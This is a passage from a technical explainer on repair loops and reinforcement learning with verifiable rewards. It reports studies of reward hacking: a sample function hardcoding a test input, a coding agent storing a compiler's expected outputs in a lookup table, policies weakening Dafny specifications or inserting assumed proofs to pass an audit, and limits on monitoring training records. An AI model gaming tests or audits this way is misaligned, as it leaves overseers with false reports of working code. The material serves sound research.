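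The full repair prompt did no better than a simple instruction to write a proof, although comparing only the fourth and fifth rows for Qwen would suggest that feedback more than doubles the success rate. Longer loops did not give repair an advantage either. After 64 attempts at 11 hard problems, Qwen had succeeded in 45% of repair runs, compared with 63% for fresh attempts, a gap that could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover, on its own 11 problems, succeeded in 25% of repair runs, compared with 75% for fresh attempts. Repair prompts were also far longer, and at equal token budgets repair still had no advantage.

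Repair seems to work best when the verifier's message largely determines the fix, as with the dialysis alarms and the obsolete syntax. GPT-4.1's gains with AutoPyVerifier's functions fit this pattern, since they were largest on countable formatting rules. When the whole approach is wrong, keeping the failed answer in the prompt can hurt more than the message helps.

### Fitting the check during revision

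Each message also tells the generator something about the check, which it can use to pass without meeting the target objective. Take the HumanEval function that finds the common elements of two lists but loses their order. Suppose the verifier runs it on [6,8,1] with [6,8,1] and reports that it expected [1,6,8] but got [8,1,6]. A good revision would sort the elements in the last step. A bad one would add two lines at the top, where `l1` is the first list:

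```python
if l1 == [6, 8, 1]:
    return [1, 6, 8]
```

Both revisions pass every test so far, but the bad one still returns [8,3] for [3,8] with [8,3], when the answer should be [3,8]. If the verifier supplies a new counterexample each round, the generator can add a special case for it, and the function will pass every reported test while remaining wrong on almost all the inputs it failed before. A counterexample is more useful for repair than a bare rejection because it identifies a failing input, but this also makes it easy for the generator to special-case that input.

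Real cases are usually less blatant. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a coding agent fixing the date library Carbon added a branch based on a setting it had seen in the visible tests. Telling models to ignore the tests may not prevent this. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) found that models fitted their code to visible tests even when explicitly told not to.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, that reward hacking can occur without any training. They had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays over five rounds, with a second copy of GPT-3.5 as the judge. The judge's scores rose well above those of human readers using the same rubric, and the human scores fell in the last round. When a copy of the judge scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The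 gap was clear when the writer and judge saw the same number of earlier drafts, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. The effect was weaker with GPT-4.

For code, hidden tests can replace the human readers. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet fix 449 real software issues, each with one test that a model had generated from the issue description. The initial fix passed this test in 229 cases, but 50 of those fixes (22%) failed the project's own hidden tests. The other 220 cases went through up to 15 rounds of revision. The revised code passed the generated test in 22 cases, but 14 of those (64%) failed the project's tests. Of the eight that passed both, one had already been solved before revision. Revision also broke two correct fixes, so the net gain was five solved issues.

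The jump from 22% to 64% is not all due to revision, because the cases that reached the loop were harder and probably had more faulty tests. But the problem remained when the model was told only whether its code had passed. Of the 14 revisions that then passed the generated test, 8 failed the project's tests.

Longer projects leave agents more room to satisfy the checks without solving the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents' programs did well on the visible tests, but hidden scores were often much lower, and more rounds of work did not reliably close the gap. In the most extreme case, an agent asked to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97%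 of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately, so a database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, which combined features in a single query. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between visible and hidden test scores as reward hacking. That definition is too broad, because combined features are harder to build and a program may be unfinished. Making some combined tests visible cut the database gap from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

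## Using a verifier as part of the reward in training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier's verdicts to change the generator, now called the policy, whereas a repair loop changes only one answer. If training rewards a wrong answer, the policy becomes more likely to write similar answers to other questions. The mistake can therefore spread, while a wrong choice by a reranker affects only one task.

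### One group of eight answers

Developers often run RLVR with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train the reasoning model it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy samples a group of $G$ answers to a question.
2. The verifier scores the answers, which gives the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*, $A_i=(r_i-\text{mean})/\text{std}$.
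4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the verifier accepts three answers in a group of eight, two of them correct and one wrong, and rejects the other five. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484.

| Answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
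| Two correct, accepted | 1 | +1.29 |
| One wrong, accepted | 1 | +1.29 |
| Five rejected | 0 | −0.77 |

The update reinforces the accepted error as much as it reinforces a correct answer. If the five rejected answers are all wrong, a perfect verifier would have given the two correct answers +1.73 and the other six −0.58, so the verifier's mistake also weakens the reinforcement of the correct answers. If one of the five were correct but in a format the verifier could not parse, training would make the model less likely to produce it.

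A wrong answer that the verifier accepts gets a larger advantage when few other answers in the group are accepted. If the verifier accepts a share $q$ of the group, each accepted answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which is 2.65 for a single acceptance among eight. This is a problem on hard questions. With the earlier generator that is right 2% of the time and the verifier with $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, about 63% of groups of eight contain at least one accepted answer, but 84% of accepted answers are wrong.

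A group gives no signal if the verifier accepts every answer or rejects every answer, because every advantage is then zero, even if some of its verdicts are wrong. If the verifier accepts each answer independently with probability $p$, the share of groups of size $G$ that give a signal is $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is 99% at $p=0.5$ but only 15% at $p=0.02$ or $p=0.98$.

GRPO limits how far one batch can move the policy. Let $\rho_i$ be an answer's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when it was sampled. Training maximises

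$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\bigl(\rho_iA_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr)-\beta D$$

where "clip" holds $\rho_i$ within the stated range and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model. With $\epsilon=0.2$, there is nothing more to gain from an accepted answer once it has become 1.2 times as likely.

This limit applies to each batch separately, so the changes compound. Best-of-64 makes an answer at most 64 times as likely as it was under the generator, and 23 successive increases of 20% exceed that. The term $\beta D$ can limit the total change, but developers often give it very little weight. *DeepSeek-R1* reports using a $\beta$ of 0.001 and replacing the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero.

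### Combining several checks

Designers usually want more than one property from an answer, and each way of combining the checks leaves a different loophole.

- A *gate* or *product* gives a reward only if every check passes. An answer must then fool all the checks at once, but one overly strict check can deny the reward to correct answers. Rewards also become rare, so more groups carry no signal.
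- An *either-or* rule gives a reward if any check passes. It rescues correct answers that one check misses, but a policy only has to fool the weakest check.
- A *weighted sum* adds the scores, so a surplus on one check can make up for failing another.
- A *staged reward* gives partial credit for reaching an intermediate stage, and a policy can settle there.
- *Dense step scores* give credit for each part of the work. A policy can collect the easy parts and leave the hard one undone, or add parts that serve no purpose.

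For example, suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each cited source adds 0.1. A wrong answer with twelve citations then scores 1.2, more than the 1.1 for a correct answer with one citation. If citations count only when the answer is correct, a wrong answer can't outscore a correct one.

DeepSeek's reward for reasoning tasks was an equally weighted sum of two scores, one for accuracy and one for putting the reasoning between set markers. A later stage added the share of words in the target language to the reward to stop the model from mixing languages. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this addition slightly lowered performance, but its designers accepted the loss because the text became easier to read.

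Dividing by the standard deviation gives small bonuses more influence than their weights suggest. Suppose a staged reward gives 1 for a verified program, 0.1 for one that only compiles, and 0 otherwise. The table compares two groups of eight programs. In the first, one program is verified, three only compile, and four do not compile. In the second, none is verified, three compile, and five do not.

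| Program | Reward | Advantage with one verified program | Advantage with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies | 1 | +2.62 | – |
| Only builds | 0.1 | −0.20 | +1.29 |
| Does not build | 0 | −0.51 | −0.77 |

When nothing verifies, a program that builds gets an advantage of +1.29, as much as the accepted answers in the first example, although its reward is a tenth of theirs. Lowering the bonus to 0.01 would not change this. The bonus stops having this effect only when a verified program appears in the same group, which rarely happens on the tasks where the bonus is meant to help.

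### A staged reward for Dafny programs

Tan's master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (May 2026), used this staged reward with Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The verifier tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification for every input. A policy could cheat by weakening the specification or telling Dafny to assume what it should prove, so programs that did either received a reward of 0.

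Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 618 programming tasks, with eight answers per task. The mean reward on 265 other tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. A program that builds but does not verify receives a reward of 0.1, so between 53% and 58% of the programs must have verified at the peak.

Many of the verified programs did not solve the intended problem. One specification required only that the result be at least zero, so the policy wrote a program that returned 0. Another included a helper function that computed the required area, and the policy's program just called it. Dafny's proofs were sound in both cases, but the specifications did not adequately capture the tasks. Tan inspected only five tasks at each checkpoint, so the share of verified programs that did not solve the intended problem is unknown.

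Tan then had a language model rate the specifications of 2,334 tasks from a wider collection and kept 1,149 of them. The cleaner tasks were much harder to learn from. Mean reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247, then fell to 0.097 by the end of training.

The next version let a 30-billion-parameter model try up to four times, with Dafny's error messages after each failure. Success on attempt $t$ earned $0.75^{t-1}$, or 1, 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42. A failed attempt earned 0.1 if it built, and tampering with the specification cost 0.5. The share of held-out tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. (The thesis also sets this 31.1% against the 9.7% of the previous run, but the 9.7% is a mean staged reward from a smaller model with one attempt.)

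Partial credit raised the share of attempts that built from about 5% to 67%, and the share that verified from 1–2% to about 10%. Tan computed advantages from the total reward over an episode. If this total is a plain sum, an episode with four programs that build but do not verify earns 0.4, almost as much as one with three failed builds followed by a success.

The policy also learned little about repair. In the training logs, 242 of the 256 successes came on the first attempt. Of the 558 episodes that began with a failure, the policy recovered in only 14, and in 293 it later replaced its program with an empty or nearly empty one.

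### Partial credit for proofs

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, published in October, designed a dense reward that is harder to collect cheaply. To certify a program, a verifier such as Dafny's has to prove many separate statements, called proof obligations. Some concern the final result (postconditions), while others concern safety, such as staying within the bounds of an array, or termination. The reward starts from the weighted share of obligations that the program meets:

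$$\Omega=\frac{\sum_c w_c\,r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here $r_c$ is the share of obligations in category $c$ that the verifier can prove, and $w_c$ is the category's weight. When the policy writes the program itself, postconditions have a weight of 1, safety 0.5 and termination 0.25.

The weights matter because some obligations are much easier to meet than others. Suppose a task has three postconditions, two safety obligations and one termination obligation. Program A meets the safety and termination obligations but no postcondition. Program B meets two postconditions and both safety obligations but may not terminate. If the three kinds of obligation had equal weights, A would score 0.67 and B 0.56, so training would favour A, which does nothing the user wanted. With the actual weights, A scores 0.43 and B 0.67.

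A policy could also try to change the list of obligations. The environment therefore fixes the number in each category before the policy writes anything, so adding a trivial loop invariant such as "true" earns nothing. An audit checks whether the program alters the specification or assumes something it should prove. The score adds 2 for full verification, subtracts 1 for an altered specification and subtracts 3 for an assumed proof. These numbers produce a strict order:

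| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified, with no cheating | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumed proof | −2 or below |

Ma and colleagues reward each episode with the score of its best submission, adjusted for a few penalties. One penalty applies when the policy submits nothing. Without it, the policy increasingly stopped submitting early in training, when most submissions scored near zero. They avoided giving credit for each turn because this gave unproductive extra turns a slightly positive value, and the policy learned to pad its episodes.

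When a task supplies a correct program and requires only a proof, the reward also depends on tests of intermediate facts taken from a hidden reference proof. When these facts were inserted into the program as loop invariants, programs with only trivial annotations passed most of the tests, because the verifier may assume an invariant while checking that the loop preserves it. Inserting each fact as a separate assertion cut the pass rate of these programs to about a third of what it had been.

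The main experiment used a 35-billion-parameter model and DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. The table shows the share of held-out tasks where the final program passed both the verifier and the audit.

| Training | Write the proof | Write the program and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 75.2% | 71.0% |
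| Dense reward | 76.7% | 93.5% |

For proofs alone, the model trained with the dense reward solved only two more of the 129 tasks than the one trained with the simple reward. For programs and proofs together, it solved 28 more of 124. Each figure is for the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks, which inflates it somewhat, but this can hardly explain a gap of 28 tasks.

Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails, where a reward of 1 or 0 gives no signal. That is probably part of the reason, but the untrained model had almost the same success rate on both kinds of task, so such groups alone do not obviously explain why the dense reward helped so much more on one of them.

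The audit was necessary because 10% to 45% of submissions, depending on model size, failed it at the start of training. The share fell to near zero for the largest model. However, the audit searches for assumed proofs using a list of forbidden constructs, so it could miss assumptions that are not on the list. In one episode the specification was impossible to satisfy, so the policy inserted an assumption and Dafny reported a complete proof. After the audit penalised this, the policy's next reasoning included the possibility that a differently worded assumption would pass.

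### Language-model scores as a dense reward

Dafny can list the obligations a program fails to meet, but most tasks have no such list. For these, Kwok and colleagues used their averaged language-model scores to give partial credit. In mathematics, they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the MATH benchmark, with 16 answers per group. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the reasoning in the answers, and they added the resulting score, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual rewards for correctness and format. With this addition, the policy reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps, averaged over three runs.

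The verifier's score is most useful when all 16 answers are wrong, because it can still rank them, but this is also when it is least constrained. If the other rewards in a group are equal and the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the division cancels the score's weight of 0.1, and the score alone determines the advantages. The policy then learns to produce whichever wrong answers the verifier scores highest.

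The gain was larger in robotics. A robot policy learned one simulated task involving a ketchup bottle, and a language model that can read images rated the robot's progress from ten frames of each attempt. Adding these ratings to the simulator's reward let the policy reach a given success rate in about 1.8 times fewer steps. The final success rate, averaged over five runs, was 0.76 with the ratings and 0.69 without them.

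By default, only attempts that the simulator counted as successful received the ratings, so a failed attempt gained nothing by looking good. Both comparisons are in training steps and leave out the compute used to run the verifier, which matters when the saving is as small as 10%.

### Fixed rules and trained models in mathematics

When DeepSeek trained its reasoning model in 2025, it scored mathematics, code and logic tasks with fixed rules for final answers and test cases for programs, not with a neural reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that neural reward models had proved vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them would have required more computing power and complicated the process. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek also dropped models that score individual steps, partly because it is hard to define a step in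 general reasoning or to judge whether one is correct.

A version of the model trained only with the simple reward went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME competition. DeepSeek still used reward models for helpfulness and safety when training the final model, but applied the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

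Huang and colleagues later measured what fixed rules miss and what a model adds. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 1,024 questions per batch and eight answers per question. In the combined verifiers, fixed rules judged every answer first, and a model judged only the answers they rejected. An answer passed if either accepted it, which was meant to recover correct answers in unusual formats. The table gives each verifier model's precision and recall on rule-rejected answers, and the policy's average benchmark score after training on two sets of problems, DeepscaleR and Skywork-OR1.

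| Verifier | Precision | Recall | DeepscaleR | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | – | – | 55.0 | 58.7 |
| Rules and an untuned 1.5B model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | – |
| Rules and the same model, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 |
| Rules and general-verifier, 1.5B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 |

The fine-tuned model is the verifier described earlier. It beat the untuned one on fixed data, but the policy learned to fool it with braces and gibberish. The fixed data did not reveal this weakness because they consisted of another model's ordinary attempts at the problems. The fine-tuned verifier's scores here come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they leave out the later collapse in accuracy.

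A more accurate verifier is not necessarily easier to exploit. The most accurate model in the table, general-verifier, gave the best result on Skywork-OR1. On a set of science questions, where the rules recognised only 47% of correct answers, training with it raised the policy's score on a graduate-level test to 45.0%, compared with 41.4% for rules alone. With the fine-tuned model, the policy scored 35.9%, slightly lower than before training.

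Huang and colleagues also attacked the verifiers directly, using 13 kinds of nonsense or manipulative answer to 471 problems. Answers with almost no content, such as a lone brace, fooled the fine-tuned model 29.5% of the time, but also fooled the untuned one 23.6% of the time. The policy never exploited the untuned model in training, perhaps because the policy was too weak to find a way. A stronger policy, or the same one trained for longer, might have found one.

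The 3-billion-parameter xVerify, which outputs a verdict without writing any reasoning first, was much more robust. Each of the main kinds of attack fooled it in about 1% of cases or fewer. When it supplied the reward, the gap between its scores and the oracle's stayed at or below 0.004 throughout training. One plausible reason is that it writes no reasoning for a misleading answer to steer. But xVerify is also larger than the fine-tuned model and was trained on different data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

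These exploits are systematic errors, which a policy can learn to trigger. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that moderate random errors, by contrast, mainly slow training.

Researchers have since returned to trained verifiers, especially for answers that rules check poorly. *ConsistRM* (2026) describes several verifiers that reason or write critiques before giving a score, including DeepSeek-GRM. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a model-based verifier supplies the reward for problems whose answers are expressions and other mathematical objects. A strong verifier helped most on the training data that was hardest to check.

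## Why optimising an imperfect check can lower correctness

When a verifier accepts more of a policy's answers after training, the policy may have got better or worse. Suppose a verifier that never rejects a correct answer accepts 60% of answers before training and 80% afterwards. Before training, 30% of the accepted answers are wrong, so 42% of all answers are correct. Whether correctness rises or falls depends on the share of accepted answers that are wrong after training.

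| Accepted answers that are wrong after training | Share of all answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 40% | 42% → 48% |
| 47.5% | 42% → 42% |
| 60% | 42% → 32% |

In the first row, the policy improved by 6 points while its reward rose by 20. This is *measurement inflation*, where the reward exaggerates a real gain. The last row shows *reward hacking* in the strict sense, because the reward rose and the target objective fell.

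Researchers define reward hacking differently. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) defines it as higher reward without improvement on the intended task, which would include the middle row. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues that compares the end of training with a reference policy, such as the model before training. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and fully optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than the reference policy's. If correctness rises from the reference's 42% to 60% and then falls to 50% by the end of training, this definition isn't met, because the policy still beats the reference.

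*Tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the reward, for example by editing the test file. The function that returned a stored answer for [6,8,1] is not an example of tampering, because the original tests ran on it unchanged. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and call the boundary imprecise. For example, Tan's Dafny policy could weaken the specification that its program had to meet. Whether that is tampering depends on whether the specification is part of the check or part of the answer.

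### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a measure and a goal. These mechanisms often occur together.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the winner's curse described earlier. When the errors are normally distributed, it only inflates the measured scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, since Bayes' rule can be used to work out how far to discount a high score. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if large errors are common enough, following a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scores.

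*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches outputs unlike those on which anyone observed the relationship between the proxy and correctness. For example, Huang and colleagues' verifier was trained on ordinary attempts at mathematics problems, and it failed on a lone brace. The relationship itself can also change. Longer solutions might be more often correct up to some length, beyond which extra length mostly means that the model is repeating itself.

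*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. One of AutoPyVerifier's functions rejects programs that contain the word "probably", so deleting the word makes a program pass without repairing it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give a similar example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

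*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The coding agent that stored a compiler's expected outputs in a lookup table is a plausible example involving a verifier, though it could also be described as a search that kept whatever scored best. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

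These categories help with diagnosis, but a developer can't use them to determine whether a given verifier can mislead training or when correctness will start to fall.

### Hackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true objective. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

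$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

so that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves one reward and worsens the other.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the true reward and the proxy form a hackable pair, because the proxy scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the two rewards never rank two sets of clean rooms in opposite orders.

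That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards, while always cleaning the kitchen, and the attic nine times in ten, earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies that may choose at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant or the two rank every policy identically. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action. Policies with equal proxy reward therefore form flat surfaces, and unless the true reward has the same surfaces in the same order, some small change in policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not remove the problem. But for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is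 neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

Language models sample their outputs at random, and training can adjust the probabilities by tiny amounts, so the pessimistic result applies to them. A verifier is hackable if it accepts even one wrong answer. Suppose a policy writes correct answers half the time and wrong answers that the verifier rejects the other half. Its acceptance and correctness are both 50%. Another policy that writes correct answers 40% of the time and the accepted wrong answer the rest of the time has 100% acceptance but only 40% correctness.

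But the definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy fails if any bad pair of policies exists, however unlikely training is to move from one to the other. The pair can even include a policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, which training would probably never find.

### When correctness falls during training

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, published in September, work out when training does move between such policies. Their argument has three premises:

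1. The verifier stays fixed. It accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones.
2. The policy has some chance of producing both correct answers and accepted errors.
3. Training raises the total probability of acceptance, which does not distinguish the two.

They model training as gradient flow, in which the policy's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. Let $a$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $h$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is one minus precision. The share of correct answers is then $a(1-h)$. Writing a dot for a rate of change, it changes at the rate

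$$(1-h)\,\dot a-a\,\dot h$$

The first term is the gain from accepting more answers, and the second is the loss from a smaller share of accepted answers being correct. Correctness falls while reward rises exactly when $a\dot h>(1-h)\dot a$. At the start of the opening example, with $a=0.6$ and $h=0.3$, each additional point of acceptance adds 0.7 points of correctness, and each additional point in $h$ removes 0.6. Correctness therefore falls if $h$ grows more than about 1.17 times as fast as acceptance.

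To find what drives $h$, divide the answers into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected answers ($N$). For each group, let $s$ be the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. The log odds $z$ of an accepted error against a correct answer then change at the rate

$$\dot z=a(1-a)\Bigl[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+h\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

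and $h$ rises whenever the bracket is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the second term in the bracket *hack bias*. This term is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so the more of them the policy produces, the more strongly training reinforces them. This can lead the policy to produce even more of them.

The first term, *leakage*, depends on what the policy learns in moving from rejected answers to correct ones. Suppose rejected answers often break the required format, correct answers usually follow it, and accepted errors always do. Learning the format then helps accepted errors even more than correct answers, so leakage is positive. If the policy learns to carry out the calculation, which is missing from accepted errors, leakage is negative and may outweigh the bias.

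The smallest case has one question and three possible answers, one from each group, whose scores the policy can adjust separately. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is $2h$, so the accepted error gains on the correct answer exactly when it is already more likely. Suppose the policy starts with 20% correct answers, 40% accepted errors and 40% rejected answers. In a numerical solution of the flow, correctness first rises to about 23%, when acceptance is near 80%, then falls to 18% at 95% acceptance and 14% at 98%. It goes to zero if training continues long enough. If the policy instead starts with 40% correct answers and 20% accepted errors, training with the same verifier makes it almost always right.

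Larger models share parameters between answers, so the initial shares do not determine the outcome. Moya and colleagues also simulated policies that choose among 48 answers to each of eight prompts, with an initial acceptance rate of two thirds. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. With the share kept at 30%, changing only the features of the rejected answers could make the decline start earlier or remove it, because the rejected answers help determine which parameter changes raise acceptance.

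### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer who relies on verdicts alone is not guaranteed to notice accepted errors in the training data, even with a record of every prompt, answer, verdict, probability and gradient.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, every answer the verifier accepts is correct, and in the other, some accepted answers are wrong. The same training procedure runs in both, with the same random choices. Both runs start with the same prompt and answer, and the verifier is the same, so the verdict and the update are the same. The same is true of every later step. An alarm based only on the training record therefore goes off in both worlds or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

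Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong isn't enough to identify them. If every correct accepted answer were wrong and every wrong one correct, the record would look the same. A monitor that sees only this record must therefore mislabel any particular answer at least half the time in one of the two cases. For the same reason, no adjustment is guaranteed to fix this, because one that makes wrong answers rarer without harming correct ones in one case makes correct answers rarer in the other.

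This result is close to a truism, since a verifier's verdicts contain no information about its own mistakes. It is useful because it covers everything a developer might compute from those verdicts, including reward curves and penalties on gradient size. But the theorem shows only that no monitor works for every conceivable definition of "correct". The record contains the text of the answers, and someone who knows the task can read `if l1 == [6, 8, 1]` and see that the function cheats. Their knowledge of the task comes from outside the record and rules out the possibility that the answer is correct. A monitoring model that understands the task can use the same kind of knowledge.

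Some experiments avoid the problem by choosing a task with a perfect check. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026) starts from an exact check of each step and degrades it in known ways, so the verifier's error can be measured.

### The digit experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the prediction on a language model with a task whose correct answers they could compute. Each prompt gives six digits, all 1s and 2s, and a rule for converting each digit into a pair of digits. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 121122 becomes 12 21 12 12 21 21. The verifier checks only the last pair. The prompt also contains a hint, such as 21 11 22 12 11 21, in which the last pair is correct but earlier pairs contain errors. If the model copies the hint, the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

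Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, on a mixture of correct solutions (30%), copied hints (30%) and solutions with a wrong final digit (40%). They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 answers per round. Acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. With a different fine-tuning mixture, correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

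The method then adds a small amount of outside information from *audits*, each of which reveals whether one accepted answer is correct. It uses the audited errors to estimate the direction in parameter space that makes accepted errors more likely, and moves the policy the opposite way. When it audits only a quarter of the accepted answers, it counts each audited error four times, which keeps the estimate correct on average but makes it noisier.

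Training a model directly away from errors can also make correct answers less likely, because the same parameters produce both. *Projected audit correction* therefore removes the part of the correction that would change total acceptance. To first order, total acceptance then stays the same, so any probability the correction takes from accepted errors goes to correct answers. Moya and colleagues prove that this lowers errors and raises correctness at a given point in training if the audits cover all the errors that the policy produces and the correction outweighs the reward's pull toward errors. If the correction stays strong enough throughout training, the share of errors among accepted answers shrinks exponentially toward a limit set by the remaining pull.

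| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| With unprojected correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| With unprojected correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers had a large effect with only about 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. The projection contributed little to this effect. It made learning faster (with full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85% with the projection and 66% without it), but the unprojected version ended with slightly higher correctness. In the idealised flow, the unprojected correction is equivalent to giving audited errors less reward. The experiment is therefore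 stronger evidence for the value of the labels than for the projection.

### How far the premises hold

The result of this experiment depended heavily on the policy already producing accepted errors. Fine-tuning had taught the model to copy the hint, and under both mixtures, copied hints and other accepted errors outnumbered correct answers before reinforcement learning began. The experiment therefore shows that GRPO can amplify an exploit that a model already uses often, but not that GRPO would discover one or that a rare exploit would spread. In the three-answer case, a rare exploit dies out. However, Huang and colleagues' policy learned to write lone braces without first being taught to do so, so discovery can happen in practice.

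Real verifiers, such as the fixed rules used to check mathematics answers, also reject some correct answers. Training can then also lower correctness by driving out correct answers in forms that the verifier does not recognise. Total correctness can fall even while the number of accepted correct answers grows. The formula for $h$ still applies among the accepted answers, as does the limit on what can be learned from the record.

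Assuming exact gradients is a milder idealisation, since ordinary steps in the simulations stayed within roughly 0.01 of the continuous flow even at the largest learning rate tested. GRPO departs further from the theory because dividing by each group's standard deviation gives extra weight to questions where acceptance is rare. The digit model still moved in the predicted direction, but the experiment did not test the formula's predicted speed.

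Developers can also change a verifier during training, for instance by adding tests that block the latest exploit. The proof doesn't cover this case because a new test adds outside information about which answers are correct, much as an audit does. Audits in the digit task used perfect labels, but a human auditor who consistently misses the same error would leave it in place.

### Penalties for drifting from the original model

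The digit experiment did not use the most common safeguard, a penalty $\beta D$ for moving away from a reference model, which is the original model in what follows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers add this penalty because a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Developers hope that a policy close to the original will keep writing answers that the verifier judges accurately.

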